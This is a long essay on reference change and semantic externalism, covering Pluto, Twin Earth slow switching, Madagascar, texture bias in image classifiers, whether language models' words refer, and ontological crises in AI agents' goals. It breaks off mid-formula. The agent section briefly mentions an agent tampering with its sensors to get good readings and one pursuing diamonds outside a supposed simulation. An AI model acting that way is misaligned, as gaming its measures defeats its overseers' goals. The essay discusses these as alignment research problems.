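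Sometimes people value the title itself. Jared Isaacman, the head of NASA, told a Senate committee in April 2026 that he wanted Pluto to be a planet again. n-tv's *Nasa-Chef entfacht Streit um Planetenstatus von Pluto neu* (2026) reports that his main concern is national honour, because Pluto was the only planet discovered by an American. Cooper's *It's been 20 years since Pluto lost planet status* (2026) quotes the planetary scientist Paul Byrne, who would restore Pluto's title but also give it to Ceres, Eris and the other dwarf planets. Isaacman could then get the title back without the distinction he values, because Pluto would be one of several planets discovered by Americans and, under the widest definition, one of more than 100 planets.

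The astrophysicist Alice Zurlo accepts the result of the 2006 vote but told National Geographic that Pluto would always be a planet to her. If she is fond of Pluto itself, she has lost only the word "planet", because the vote did not change Pluto.

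## Moving between Earth and Twin Earth without noticing

The astronomers who voted in Prague knew they were changing what "planet" covered. If semantic externalism is true, a word can also come to apply to something else without its user noticing. Tyler Burge described such a change in *Individualism and Self-Knowledge* (1988), and philosophers now call it slow switching.

Suppose someone carries Nora, who knows no chemistry, to Twin Earth in her sleep and leaves her there in place of her double. She wakes in what looks like her own bedroom, notices no difference, and goes on using the word "water" as before. On the first morning she points at a glass of XYZ and says "that's water". Externalists count this as false, because her word still applies to H2O. After she has spent years drinking XYZ and talking to people whose word "water" has always applied to it, most externalists count the same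 sentence as true.

Similar switches can happen on Earth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) points out that British and American English use "chicory" and "endive" the opposite way round, and that many people can't tell the two salad greens apart. An American who settles in London may therefore start to mean a different plant by "chicory" without realising it. *Agent-Relative Fallacies* (2010) gives the example of "billion", which traditionally meant a million million in Britain but a thousand million in the United States.

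### How long a switch takes

Mandik (2010), in *The Slow-switching Slowdown Showdown*, asks how externalists can explain the speed of the change. Suppose Nora moves at the age of 30, and her word applies to whichever liquid makes up most of the samples she has ever called "water". If she meets samples at a steady rate, XYZ's share of them after t years is

t / (30 + t),

so the switch happens when she is 60. But perhaps old samples matter less as her memories of them fade. If each sample loses half its weight every h years, XYZ's share is roughly

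1 − 2^(−t/h).

With h = 2, the share reaches a half after two years and 90 per cent in just under seven. Externalism alone gives no reason to prefer either formula, and it doesn't specify what share is enough. Putnam didn't specify this either in his account of an Earth with both liquids. If what Nora's word refers to depends on the people she defers to, the amount she drinks may hardly matter, and the switch happens when she joins their community.

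The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* discusses the view of the philosopher Jane Heal. She observes that in the first few days someone like Nora would explain "water" with a mixed set of examples, which might include the liquid in this glass, last week's bath and the ice she skated on last winter. Heal thinks the switch consists in specimens from the new planet becoming the standard for the word. This is a plausible account of what changes, but it doesn't give a date for the change.

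### What happens to the old concept

Philosophers have proposed several accounts of Nora's concepts after the switch:

- Replacement: she loses her old concept and has only one that applies to XYZ.
- Addition: she keeps the old concept and gains a second one, without realising that she has two.
- Fusion: she has a concept that applies to both liquids.
- Indeterminacy: there is no fact about which liquid her word applies to.

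One argument for replacement starts from a sentence Nora might say on Twin Earth: "Water is all I drink now, but years ago I drank water with gin." The first "water" applies to XYZ, since that is what she drinks now. She is comparing her past and present habits with one liquid, so the second "water" must apply to XYZ too. Heal replies that the argument works just as well in reverse. The second "water" applies to H2O, because Nora is remembering what she drank on Earth, so the first must apply to H2O too.

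Gibbons (1996), in *Externalism and Knowledge of Content*, defends addition. He sees how contact with a new substance could give someone a new concept, but not how it could take an old one away. In his example, someone has two look-alike cousins called Vinnie, one on each side of her family, and thinks they are one man. At dinner with her mother's relatives, she remembers a wedding and says that Vinnie can dance. She means the cousin who was at the wedding. Later, remembering a party on her father's side, she says the same sentence and means the other cousin.

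This makes it plausible that one word can express two concepts in the same person. It works less well for general beliefs. Nora's belief that water puts out fires may rest on fires she saw on both planets, and so have no single source. Gibbons accepts that many of the thoughts about Vinnie are not determinately about either cousin, and suggests treating them along the lines of Field's partial reference.

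### Whether Nora knows what she is thinking

In *Content and Self-Knowledge*, Boghossian (1989) argued that externalism makes it hard to explain how people know their own thoughts. Someone in a place full of counterfeit coins doesn't know that a coin is genuine unless she can rule out that it is counterfeit. If Nora has been switched back and forth several times, the possibility that she is thinking about the other liquid is just as relevant. She can rule it out only by investigating her surroundings, so she can't know by reflection which thought she has.

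Burge answers that some judgments about one's own thoughts are self-verifying. Nora thinks that water is wet in the course of judging "I am thinking that water is wet". "Water" applies to the same thing in the thought and in the judgment, so the judgment is true on either planet.

Gibbons adds that Nora's belief about what she is thinking is not true by accident. The belief takes its content from the thought, so if she had been thinking about XYZ, she would have believed that she was thinking about XYZ. By contrast, a person who sees a real duck on a pond with lifelike decoys may fail to know that it is a duck, because she would have believed the same thing about a decoy.

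Boghossian objects that such judgments are too unusual to explain how people know their own minds. A judgment about what someone thought a moment ago does not verify itself, and neither does a judgment about what she believes or wants. He also doubts that they are knowledge at all. In outline, his argument from memory is:

1. If Nora forgets nothing, she will know later whatever she knows now.
2. She forgets nothing.
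3. After a switch, she will not know whether her present thought was about H2O or XYZ.
4. So she does not know this now.

The first step is doubtful because people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. In the philosopher Anthony Brueckner's example, a driver who knows there is a barn nearby may lose that knowledge by entering a county full of fake barns. Burge rejects the third step because he holds that memory preserves the content of a past thought. On his view, Nora can still know that she thought water was wet, even if she cannot say how that thought differs from one about XYZ.

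Other externalists thought that the contents of memories change with a person's surroundings. Peter Ludlow defended this view by appealing to the purpose of memory. If Nora once learned that people can drown in water, it is useful for her to remember on Twin Earth that they can drown in the liquid there. In *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, Richardson complains that both sides have overlooked what scientists know about memory.

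Burge's reply shows that Nora can be right about her present thought, but she cannot use the reply to find out whether her word "water" applies to both H2O and XYZ.

### An inference that only looks valid

Boghossian's second argument concerns reasoning. Philosophers often call the liquid on Twin Earth "twater". In *Further thoughts on the transparency of mental content*, he uses an inference like this one, which Nora might make after the switch:

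1. Whoever floats on water gets wet.
2. The singer Pavarotti once floated on water.
3. So Pavarotti once got wet.

Suppose that she has both concepts, that the first premise draws on her present surroundings, and that the second is a memory from Earth. Her reasoning is then:

1. Whoever floats on twater gets wet.
2. Pavarotti once floated on water.
3. So Pavarotti once got wet.

The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. Nora can't find the mistake however carefully she reflects, because both premises seem to her to be about the same liquid. Boghossian thinks this threatens the distinction between lacking information and reasoning badly with the information one has. A rational person may have many false beliefs, but she ought to be able to avoid simple fallacies just by thinking.

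Whether Nora commits a fallacy depends on the account of her concepts:

| Account | Premise 1 is about | Premise 2 is about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| replacement, with changed memories | XYZ | XYZ | valid, but premise 2 is false |
| addition | XYZ | H2O | invalid |
| addition, with the remembered content used throughout | H2O | H2O | valid, and both premises are true |
| fusion | either liquid | either liquid | valid, and both premises are true |

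Michael Tye once defended the view in the first row. Burge defends the third, arguing that when someone reasons from a memory, the content the memory preserves can carry over to the rest of the argument. The word in one premise then depends on the word in the other, much as "it" depends on an earlier noun.

Another reply is that Nora tacitly assumes that twater is water. With that premise, her reasoning is valid and her only mistake is about chemistry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* attributes a version of this reply to its own author, T. Parent. Boghossian objects that Nora could not deliberately think "twater is water", because she doesn't know that she has two concepts. If the thought did occur to her, she would take it as the trivial thought that water is water. The reply also risks a regress, because the concepts in the tacit premise would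 seem to need further assumptions to connect them with those in the argument.

Mark Sainsbury and Tye, in later work, avoid the extra premise. They say that Nora reasonably treats the two uses of "water" as the same, since she has no evidence of a switch. Boghossian replies that treating two uses as the same isn't always reasonable. He mentions a television pundit who said that nobody had helped him when he was on welfare. But the pundit could have noticed his mistake by thinking about what he had said, while Nora would need a chemist to discover hers. That is a good reason to count hers as a mistake of fact, even if the false premise is hard to write down. This means giving up, as Sainsbury and Tye do, the principle that a rational person can always avoid simple fallacies by reflection. One can keep the principle by denying that Nora is fully rational. Roy Sorensen takes this view of such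 cases, arguing that being rational, like being moral, can be a matter of luck.

### How "Madagascar" moved to an island

Names have shifted in this way outside thought experiments. Gareth Evans gave the example of "Madagascar" in *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973). According to the summary in *Proper Name Change* (Sattig 1998), the name originally belonged to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo applied it to an island off the coast, thinking he was following local usage, and it is now the island's name.

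According to Paul Pelliot's notes on Marco Polo, published online by the Digital Silk Road Project, "Madagascar" comes from a misreading of a name for Mogadishu, a port on the mainland. Polo called the place an island, but he had no clear idea of East Africa, and Arabic uses one word for both islands and peninsulas. Arabic writers of his time knew the real island but had other names for it. Near the end of the fifteenth century, Martin Behaim put an island called Madagascar on his globe. So mapmakers may have had more to do with the change than Polo did, but the name still moved from the mainland to the island by mistake.

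A theory based only on the first naming gives the wrong result for "Madagascar." Each speaker meant to use the name as the previous speaker did, so the theory implies that it still refers to a place on the mainland and that everyone who uses it for the island is wrong. Evans also imagined a nurse who accidentally swaps two babies after their mothers have named them. If nobody discovers the mistake, the man everyone knows as Jack has that name because his supposed mother gave it to another baby.

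Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information speakers associate with it. After centuries of maps and voyages, nearly all the information associated with "Madagascar" comes from the island. Kripke answered in *Naming and Necessity* that use of the name for the island had become so widespread that it overrode the link with the earlier use. His answer gives the right result, but it means the first naming and the intention to follow earlier speakers do not always settle what a name refers to.

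Santambrogio, in *Did Madagascar undergo a change in referent?*, argues that no name changed its referent and that people created a new name instead. In Kripke's example, an owner calls his aardvark "Napoleon". The emperor's name doesn't change, and the owner can sensibly say that Napoleon is not Napoleon. But the owner knows that he is naming a pet, while the people who first applied "Madagascar" to the island thought they were repeating an existing name. Even if the island's name is new, a theory still has to explain how people created it without intending to.

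### What would satisfy her old wishes

Before she left Earth, Nora hoped that the water in the world's lakes would stay clean, and she promised her neighbours to protect it. Twenty years later she is campaigning to save a lake of XYZ. Whether this does anything to fulfil her old hope depends on what has happened to her concept:

| Account | What the old hope is now about | Does saving the lake of XYZ help to fulfil it? |
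|---|---|---|
| replacement | XYZ | yes |
| addition | H2O | no |
| fusion | both liquids | yes, but the lakes on Earth still matter too |
| indeterminacy | neither liquid in particular | neither definitely yes nor definitely no |

The first row depends on the assumption that her hopes change along with her memories. If they do, she no longer has any hopes about the lakes on Earth, though she never decided to give them up.

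A promise is different, because other people rely on what Nora said when she made it. Her neighbours on Earth were talking about H2O, so saving XYZ does not keep the promise on any of the four accounts. On the replacement account, she can no longer think about what she promised. When she says "I promised to protect water", she is reporting a promise about XYZ that she never made. Adapting to a new liquid is useful for a warning about drowning, but a promise ought not to change just because the person who made it has moved, so Ludlow's defence of changing memories is much less convincing here.

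On the addition account she remembers the right promise but may misapply it:

1. I promised to protect water.
2. This lake is full of water.
3. So protecting this lake helps to keep my promise.

Here the first premise is about H2O and the second is about XYZ, and the conclusion is false, unlike the one about Pavarotti. She can't rely on Burge's self-verifying judgments, because thinking "I want to protect water" doesn't guarantee that she has a desire about the liquid she is thinking of.

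Sanford Goldberg suggests interpreting a person's memories by asking what she would say if she learned of the switch. The same test can be applied to wishes. Nora might say that she had only ever cared about the lakes at home. Or she might say that she wanted people to have something clean to drink and swim in, in which case saving XYZ serves her purpose whatever her word applied to.

But her answer might not reveal what she had hoped for all along. Gibbons argues that learning of the switch gives her two new concepts, one for each liquid, and that neither is the concept she had on Earth, where she had never distinguished them. So she may be deciding what to want from now on. She can change a hope on her own, but she would need her neighbours' agreement to change the promise.

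## Image classifiers: categories learned from surface features

An image classifier learns its categories from samples, much as Nora learned the word "water". A classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label. Engineers collect pictures that people have already labelled, and a training program adjusts the classifier until its labels match, so engineers don't write the rule that connects pixels to labels. Many rules can fit the same labelled pictures, which raises a version of the qua problem.

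Suppose engineers want to sort photographs of waterbirds from photographs of land birds. In their labelled examples, every waterbird has water behind it and every land bird has land. At least two rules get all the examples right:

| The classifier goes by | Duck on a lake | Woodpecker in a wood | Duck in a wood | Woodpecker over a lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the bird | waterbird | land bird | waterbird | land bird |
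| the background | waterbird | land bird | land bird | waterbird |

The training distribution is the population of pictures that the examples come from, including how common each sort of picture is. Here it contains only the first two sorts. The background is a spurious feature, meaning it predicts the label in the training distribution but doesn't make the label correct. Whether a feature is spurious depends on what people want the labels for. An ecologist sorting the same photographs by habitat would want the classifier to use the background and ignore the bird.

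The training examples are consistent with far more than two rules. If k new pictures lie outside the training distribution, there are 2ᵏ ways to assign them one of two labels each, all consistent with the examples. Including a few examples with unusual backgrounds may not help much. If 95 per cent of the examples have the usual background, the background rule gets 95 per cent of them right, and a classifier can memorise the rest.

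Engineers usually test a classifier on pictures they kept back from training. Because these pictures also come from the training distribution, the test can't separate rules that differ only outside it. As a result, models trained by the same procedure, with only the random starting values changed, can score equally well in testing but behave differently in use, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

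### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested which features classifiers use by giving them pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another. They used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to give a cat the skin of an elephant, for example. They made 1,280 pictures this way from 16 everyday categories and showed them to people and to four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard type of image classifier. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

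Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96 per cent of the time. The figures for the networks were 43 per cent for AlexNet, 31 for GoogLeNet, 22 for ResNet-50 and 17 for VGG-16. ResNet-50's first choice for the cat with the elephant's skin was "Indian elephant".

Their test of a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels helps to explain this. Such patches are too small to show an animal's outline, but for 70 per cent of ordinary photographs the right label was still among the network's top five choices out of 1,000. A classifier can therefore predict ImageNet labels fairly well without using overall shape.

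Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which kept the labels and most of the shapes but made texture useless as a guide. A new ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81 per cent of the time. The repainted pictures served the same purpose as the varied samples in Devitt's answer to the qua problem, because they ruled out a feature that the original samples had shared. But the new network's first choice was right for only 60 per cent of ordinary photographs, compared with 76 per cent for the original network, so texture had helped on the pictures that engineers were using to judge success.

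### Whether the feature was texture

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that the repainted pictures favoured texture, because the elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat, and such textures also carried colour and pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

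Burgert and colleagues instead removed one feature at a time from 800 photographs, which they showed to 20 people and various networks. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a network trained on captioned pictures.

| Change to the photograph | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
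|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 shuffle (overall shape) | 97 | 83 | 94 | 96 |
| 6 × 6 shuffle (local shape) | 76 | 28 | 62 | 76 |
| smoothing (texture) | 98 | 80 | 87 | 95 |
| no colour | 100 | 92 | 95 | 98 |

They conclude that the older networks relied mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear. However, the changes to the pictures were not equally strong. By the researchers' measures, almost the same smoothing left about half the texture, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. ResNet-50 may have kept 80 per cent of its accuracy partly because so much texture remained. Comparing the columns is safer, since people and networks saw the same changes. The network with basic training lost much more accuracy than people did from both smoothing and shuffling.

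The features that networks relied on also varied with their training images. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on overhead images of land relied more on texture.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the original test on other grounds. In some of its pictures, one of the two features is impossible to recognise, such as a keyboard under elephant skin. Its score also hides how well a network recognises either feature. If nₛ answers match the shape and nₜ match the texture, the score for shape is

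nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ),

which is 0.8 for a network that gets 80 per cent of the shapes and 20 per cent of the textures, and also for one that gets 8 per cent and 2 per cent.

Kim and colleagues made 6,000 clearer pictures, using some categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and others recognised by texture, such as strawberries. They also gave partial credit when a network ranked the right label high but not first. On this test, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the old test. But the new pictures present each feature in a pure form, so they reveal more about which features a network can use than about which one decides the label when the two conflict.

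The older result also still appears in tests where shape and texture conflict. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports such a test, using objects with the texture of another category. Standard networks still classified these objects mostly by texture, while networks whose training included guidance from language relied more on shape.

These researchers disagree about how much ordinary classifiers use texture, and partly about what texture is. But they all found that networks trained differently can learn to use different features, even if the categories have the same names.

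### Changing the request, or naming one sample

Vision-language models take both pictures and text and answer in words, so people can tell them which feature to use. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested many of these models on the elephant-skinned cat and similar pictures. On multiple-choice questions, 53 to 74 per cent of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture matched the shape, depending on the model. That is well above ResNet-50's 22 per cent but well below the figure for people.

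They also changed the wording of the request, for example by asking a model to identify the main shape in the picture. Changing the wording alone moved one model's figure from 49 to 72 per cent, with little effect on how often its answer matched either feature. The model itself had not changed, so one can't find out which pictures it classes as cats without specifying a request. People's use of "water" also shifted with context in Tobia and colleagues' experiments.

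A more recent experiment resembles Kripke's baptism of gold. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, showed five vision-language models a picture of an object with an invented name. The object might be a chair called a "blomwich", a cross between a boar and a toaster, or something entirely new. The models then saw an altered version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether the name could apply to both. Thirty people did the same for some of the pictures, giving 2,400 ratings.

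For both people and models, adding or removing parts and distorting the shape mattered more than changing the texture. But the models extended the names much further. Halfway through a series of 20 alterations, people's average rating had fallen below 3 for missing parts and for distorted shape, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6.

This doesn't necessarily mean the models had formed broader categories. When Tür and colleagues paired completely different objects, one model still gave a 6 30 per cent of the time, so some of its high ratings may reflect a tendency to agree. The five models were also small or already dated when the results appeared.

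People, unlike the models, were much stricter about new objects than familiar ones. By the last alteration, they rated new objects two points lower. Tür and colleagues connect this with psychological essentialism, arguing that people think a familiar kind has a nature that surface changes don't affect. A simpler explanation is that people have seen many chairs, including broken ones, and know how much chairs can vary. When they have seen only one example of a new kind of object, they don't know how much that kind can vary.

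### Asking which rule was meant

If the examples fit several rules, engineers can try to find some of those rules and ask a person to choose. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose a method with two stages. In the first, a training program produces several predictors at once, using the labelled examples together with unlabelled pictures from the setting where people will use the classifier. Leaving out a term that stops a predictor from giving every new picture the same label, the program minimises

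Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ Σᵢ<ⱼ I(fᵢ; fⱼ).

Here L(fᵢ) measures how badly predictor fᵢ fits the labelled examples. The term I(fᵢ; fⱼ) is the mutual information between two predictors' answers on the unlabelled pictures, which measures how much knowing one set of answers helps to predict the other. The number λ sets the weight given to mutual information. Making one predictor always contradict another would not help, because its answers could still be predicted exactly from the other's.

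Suppose the unlabelled photographs show each sort of bird equally often against each background. The bird rule and the background rule then fit all the examples, and their predictions on the unlabelled photographs are independent, so the two rules together minimise both sums. In the second stage, a person labels a few pictures on which the predictors disagree. If she labels a duck in a wood "waterbird", the engineers keep the predictor that classifies by the bird.

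This takes much less work than labelling a whole new collection. But it only reveals a choice if the unlabelled pictures include cases where the features don't occur together. Before the 1930s, for example, nobody could have used it to ask whether "water" covered heavy water. The person may also never have considered such a case. Her label is then a new decision, which the engineers could easily mistake for a report of what she had already meant.

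### Raccoons and coffeepots for language models

An image classifier works only from a thing's appearance, whereas people can tell a language model what is inside the thing. In *You are what you're for*, Zhang, She and colleagues (2023) gave two early language models, GPT-3 and BLOOM, stories in which something changes. The models' answers depended most on what the thing was for, then on what it was made of, and least on how it looked.

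*Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023) includes two of Keil's stories for children. GPT-4 answered that the raccoon made to look like a skunk was still a raccoon, because of its genes, and that the altered coffeepot was now a bird feeder. The older children Keil tested had given the same two answers. GPT-3.5, an earlier model, called the animal both a skunk and a raccoon. These are single answers to famous stories, and according to the paper, the stories may have been in the models' training data.

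Zhang and colleagues suggest that language alone may be enough to produce essentialist beliefs. Their results show that a system with no experience of animals can give essentialist answers. But essentialists wrote much of the text these models learned from, so the models may be reproducing patterns in what people say about raccoons. The experiments are also an imperfect test of whether models classify things by their hidden nature, because the story states what is inside the thing as plainly as what is outside, whereas Putnam's speakers in 1750 did not know what water was made of.

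### Whether a model's words refer

A language model's answer about water is evidence about the extension of its word "water" only if that word has an extension. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways in which the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. If ants happen to trace it in the sand, it is about nobody. But if a student called Luke writes it after reading one mistaken sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, it is false but still about Peano, because a chain of speakers of the kind Kripke described connects Luke to him.

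A language model that learned from text has also received its words from people who used them to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the model's lack of contact with the world does not in itself prevent its words from referring. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) applies this point to Twin Earth, where two physically identical text-only systems could refer to different liquids by "water", one to H2O and the other to XYZ, because they got the word from different communities. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Cappelen and Josh Dever likewise hold that nobody can find out what a system's symbols are about by examining its internal computations.

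The main disagreement is about intentions. Kripke required speakers to intend to use a word for what others use it for, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that Putnam did too. Mandelkern and Linzen think a very undemanding intention might be enough, the sort a child has without ever thinking about reference, and they leave open whether language models have it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that externalism doesn't make intentions unnecessary. A person can intend to refer to a thing while knowing nothing about its nature, so Luke's ignorance of Peano doesn't show that he could refer to him without an intention.

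Here the parallel between "water" and a classifier's label breaks down. Both start from samples that fit many kinds. But on Putnam's account, a speaker in 1750 also intended to name whatever liquid the samples were, and would have accepted correction from a chemist. An image classifier has no evident intention of that sort. Its label depends only on the pixels x, so if a lake of H2O and a lake of XYZ produce the same picture, then

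f(x) is the same for both,

whatever the lakes contain. A chemist's discovery can't change this, and neither can retraining, as long as the pictures match. A language model can at least take in the chemist's report and change its answer, though whether it was trying to track the liquid all along is part of the dispute about intentions.

The people who labelled the pictures may have meant H2O by "water", in which case the classifier mislabels the lake of XYZ. But they would have given the same pictures that label if they had meant any clear liquid that fills lakes, so an engineer has to ask them which they meant.

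## An agent that values jade and learns there are two minerals

Suppose engineers build an agent, a system that chooses actions to reach a goal, and give it the goal of collecting jade. They can state the goal as a utility function, which gives each state of the world a score, with more jade scoring higher. Those states belong to the agent's model of the world, and a capable agent will sometimes replace its model with a better one. If the utility function counts kilograms of jade and the new model contains only minerals, the agent can no longer work out a score. Programmers call the set of things in a model its ontology, so de Blanc (2011) called this problem an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

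De Blanc's example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It calculates the temperature from the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Engineers could avoid the problem by stating the goal in terms of sensor readings, since the sensors stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people who build an agent want it to change its surroundings, and an agent that only pursues good readings may tamper with its sensors.

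### From four squares to five

De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of states. For each action x, a table of probabilities Tˣ gives the chance of moving from any state to any other. A second table, A, gives the chance of each sensor reading in each state. The aim is to find a map φ that translates every state of the new model into probabilities over states of the old one. The agent can then score a new state s by averaging the old scores:

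U₁(s) = Σᵣ φ(r | s) U₀(r).

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a map ψ from the old model to the new one. A good pair of maps lets either model stand in for the other:

1. Start with a state of the new model and translate it into the old model with φ.
2. Use the old model to predict what an action would do.
3. Translate the prediction back with ψ and compare it with what the new model predicts directly.
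4. Do the same in the other direction, and compare the sensor readings that the two models predict.

A program then adjusts φ and ψ to make the total mismatch as small as possible:

Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

Here D is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), between matching columns of two tables. The divergence is zero when the probabilities p and q are the same, and large when something likely under p is very unlikely under q.

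De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The program found several solutions that no small change would improve, and the best of ten runs gave the map in the second row of this table. The third row shows de Blanc's own goal. The last row applies his map to a goal he didn't consider.

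| Square in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square it translates to | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Score if the goal was old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score if the goal was old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. This case is easy because the agent can see when it has reached the end. The middle square gets half a point for the goal in the last row, though nobody decided that it was half as good. De Blanc notes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true of the ends, but by his figures the middle square of the five comes back as itself only 28 per cent of the time.

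In the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought it premature to look for an algorithm when the choice of model raises so many philosophical questions. Another asked why de Blanc used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes if the two distributions being compared are swapped. He partly answers this by treating each model's own predictions as true and the translated ones as approximations, but he doesn't say why this measure is better than others. He presents the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

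### Eight maps with the same predictions

A worse problem for jade is that preserving every old prediction may not settle the agent's goal. Suppose the old model has two states for a polished green stone, "jade", which scores 1, and "perfect imitation", which scores 0, and predicts the same readings for both. The new model has three sorts of stone (nephrite, jadeite and a lookalike), and all three give those readings too. Each can translate to either old state, so there are 2³ = 8 maps with the same predictions. De Blanc's measure penalises the two maps that leave an old state unused, but the other six tie. One of the six translates both minerals to "jade", another translates only nephrite to "jade", and a third translates only the lookalike to "jade".

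De Blanc deliberately requires φ to depend on the structure of the models and not on how anyone has labelled the states. The tie follows because "jade" and "perfect imitation" differ only in their labels and scores.

If the old model has no state for imitations, the tie disappears, because all three stones translate to "jade". The method then counts anything that gives the right readings as jade, just as Mellor counted XYZ as water. How the method classifies the lookalike therefore depends on whether the agent had thought of imitations before it met one.

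### Coins, diamonds and ghosts

In 2012 Wei Dai applied the idea to people. His *Ontological crisis in humans* describes a robot that collects loose change around a house. A prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function no longer receives coins as input. Dai thinks people who learn physics avoid this by keeping their old model and values and adding rules for the few occasions when physics matters. Damour did roughly the same when he found two minerals in jade and went on calling both jade. Dai doubts that this will keep working if people can one day copy or merge their minds, and he suspects there may be no principled way to translate human values into physics. A commenter replied that the problem is too many acceptable translations rather than none.

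LessWrong's glossary gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear case of an ontological crisis. Dai disagrees, because a world without God still consists of people and objects. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that the name covers problems that differ greatly in difficulty. Heat is an easy case, because a law connects it with the motion of molecules. States such as pain are harder, because different physical systems can realise them in different ways, and jade is more like pain in this respect. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) notes that writers usually choose examples with fairly obvious answers.

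Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how to write a program that makes as much diamond as possible, an example in which it was meant to be obvious what counts as diamond. *Ontology identification problem*, on the AI alignment website Arbital, imagines an agent that knows about atoms but not about nuclei, and counts carbon atoms bound to four others. When it learns about protons, it ought to redefine carbon as atoms with six of them. It then meets carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, and has to decide whether diamond made from it counts. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* settles this in advance by allowing any number of neutrons. That required knowing about neutrons, whereas the engineers who wrote "jade" did not know about the two minerals.

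Arbital also describes what might happen to an agent that can't redefine anything. If it can consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms, the simplest explanation of nuclear physics may be that a giant computer made of such atoms is simulating the results. The agent would then try to make diamonds outside the simulation. The equivalent for jade is a utility function that counts jade only if jade is a single mineral. If jade is two minerals, as the chemists say, the score is zero whatever the agent does, so its choices depend entirely on the tiny chance that the chemists are wrong.

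John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* explains why better information doesn't remove the difficulty. People value things they infer rather than observe, such as trees and other people's happiness, and they want the real thing, not just evidence of it. But these things exist first in their own model of the world, and may not exist outside it. Someone who believes in ghosts, for example, may value their happiness. If a machine uses her model to help her, it will make false predictions, but if it uses a better model, that model will contain no ghosts to make happy. The machine also can't learn everything she values from her choices. If an owner bought both kinds of jade because she thought they were one, her purchases don't show which she would want now that she can tell them apart.

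In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski questions the assumption that preferences must assign numbers to complete physical configurations of the universe. If they need not, an agent could prefer having jade to not having it without scoring arrangements of particles. It would still have to decide whether a kilogram of the lookalike counts as jade.

Stuart Armstrong calls the general phenomenon model splintering. In *Model splintering formalism*, a model consists of a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. A finer model adds features, such as whether a stone contains sodium. A goal splinters when there are several natural ways to restate it with the new features and these conflict in cases that can arise. If all green stones contained sodium and no others did, an agent that counted green stones and one that counted sodium-bearing stones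 would always get the same total, so adding the sodium feature would not splinter the goal. Their totals would differ if even one green stone lacked sodium.

### Three mines

Suppose the agent has always scored one unit for each kilogram of jade and can open only one of three mines. Mine A holds 100 kg of jadeite, mine B 80 kg of nephrite, and mine C 150 kg of a lookalike. The agent thinks "jade" most likely refers to both minerals.

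| What "jade" means | Credence | Mine A | Mine B | Mine C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both minerals | 0.5 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| nephrite only | 0.3 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| anything that looks and wears like jade | 0.2 | 100 | 80 | 150 |
| Expected value | | 70 | 80 | 30 |

Mine A, for example, has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 100 = 70. A different mine is best under each reading. Mine B has the highest expected value, although mine A is best under the most likely reading.

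This is because the average takes account of how much is at stake on each reading. Seventy per cent of the agent's credence is on readings that rank A above B, so A would win a vote. But A is only 20 units better on those readings and 80 units worse on the other. If p is the credence that only nephrite counts, A has the higher expected value when

20(1 − p) > 80p,
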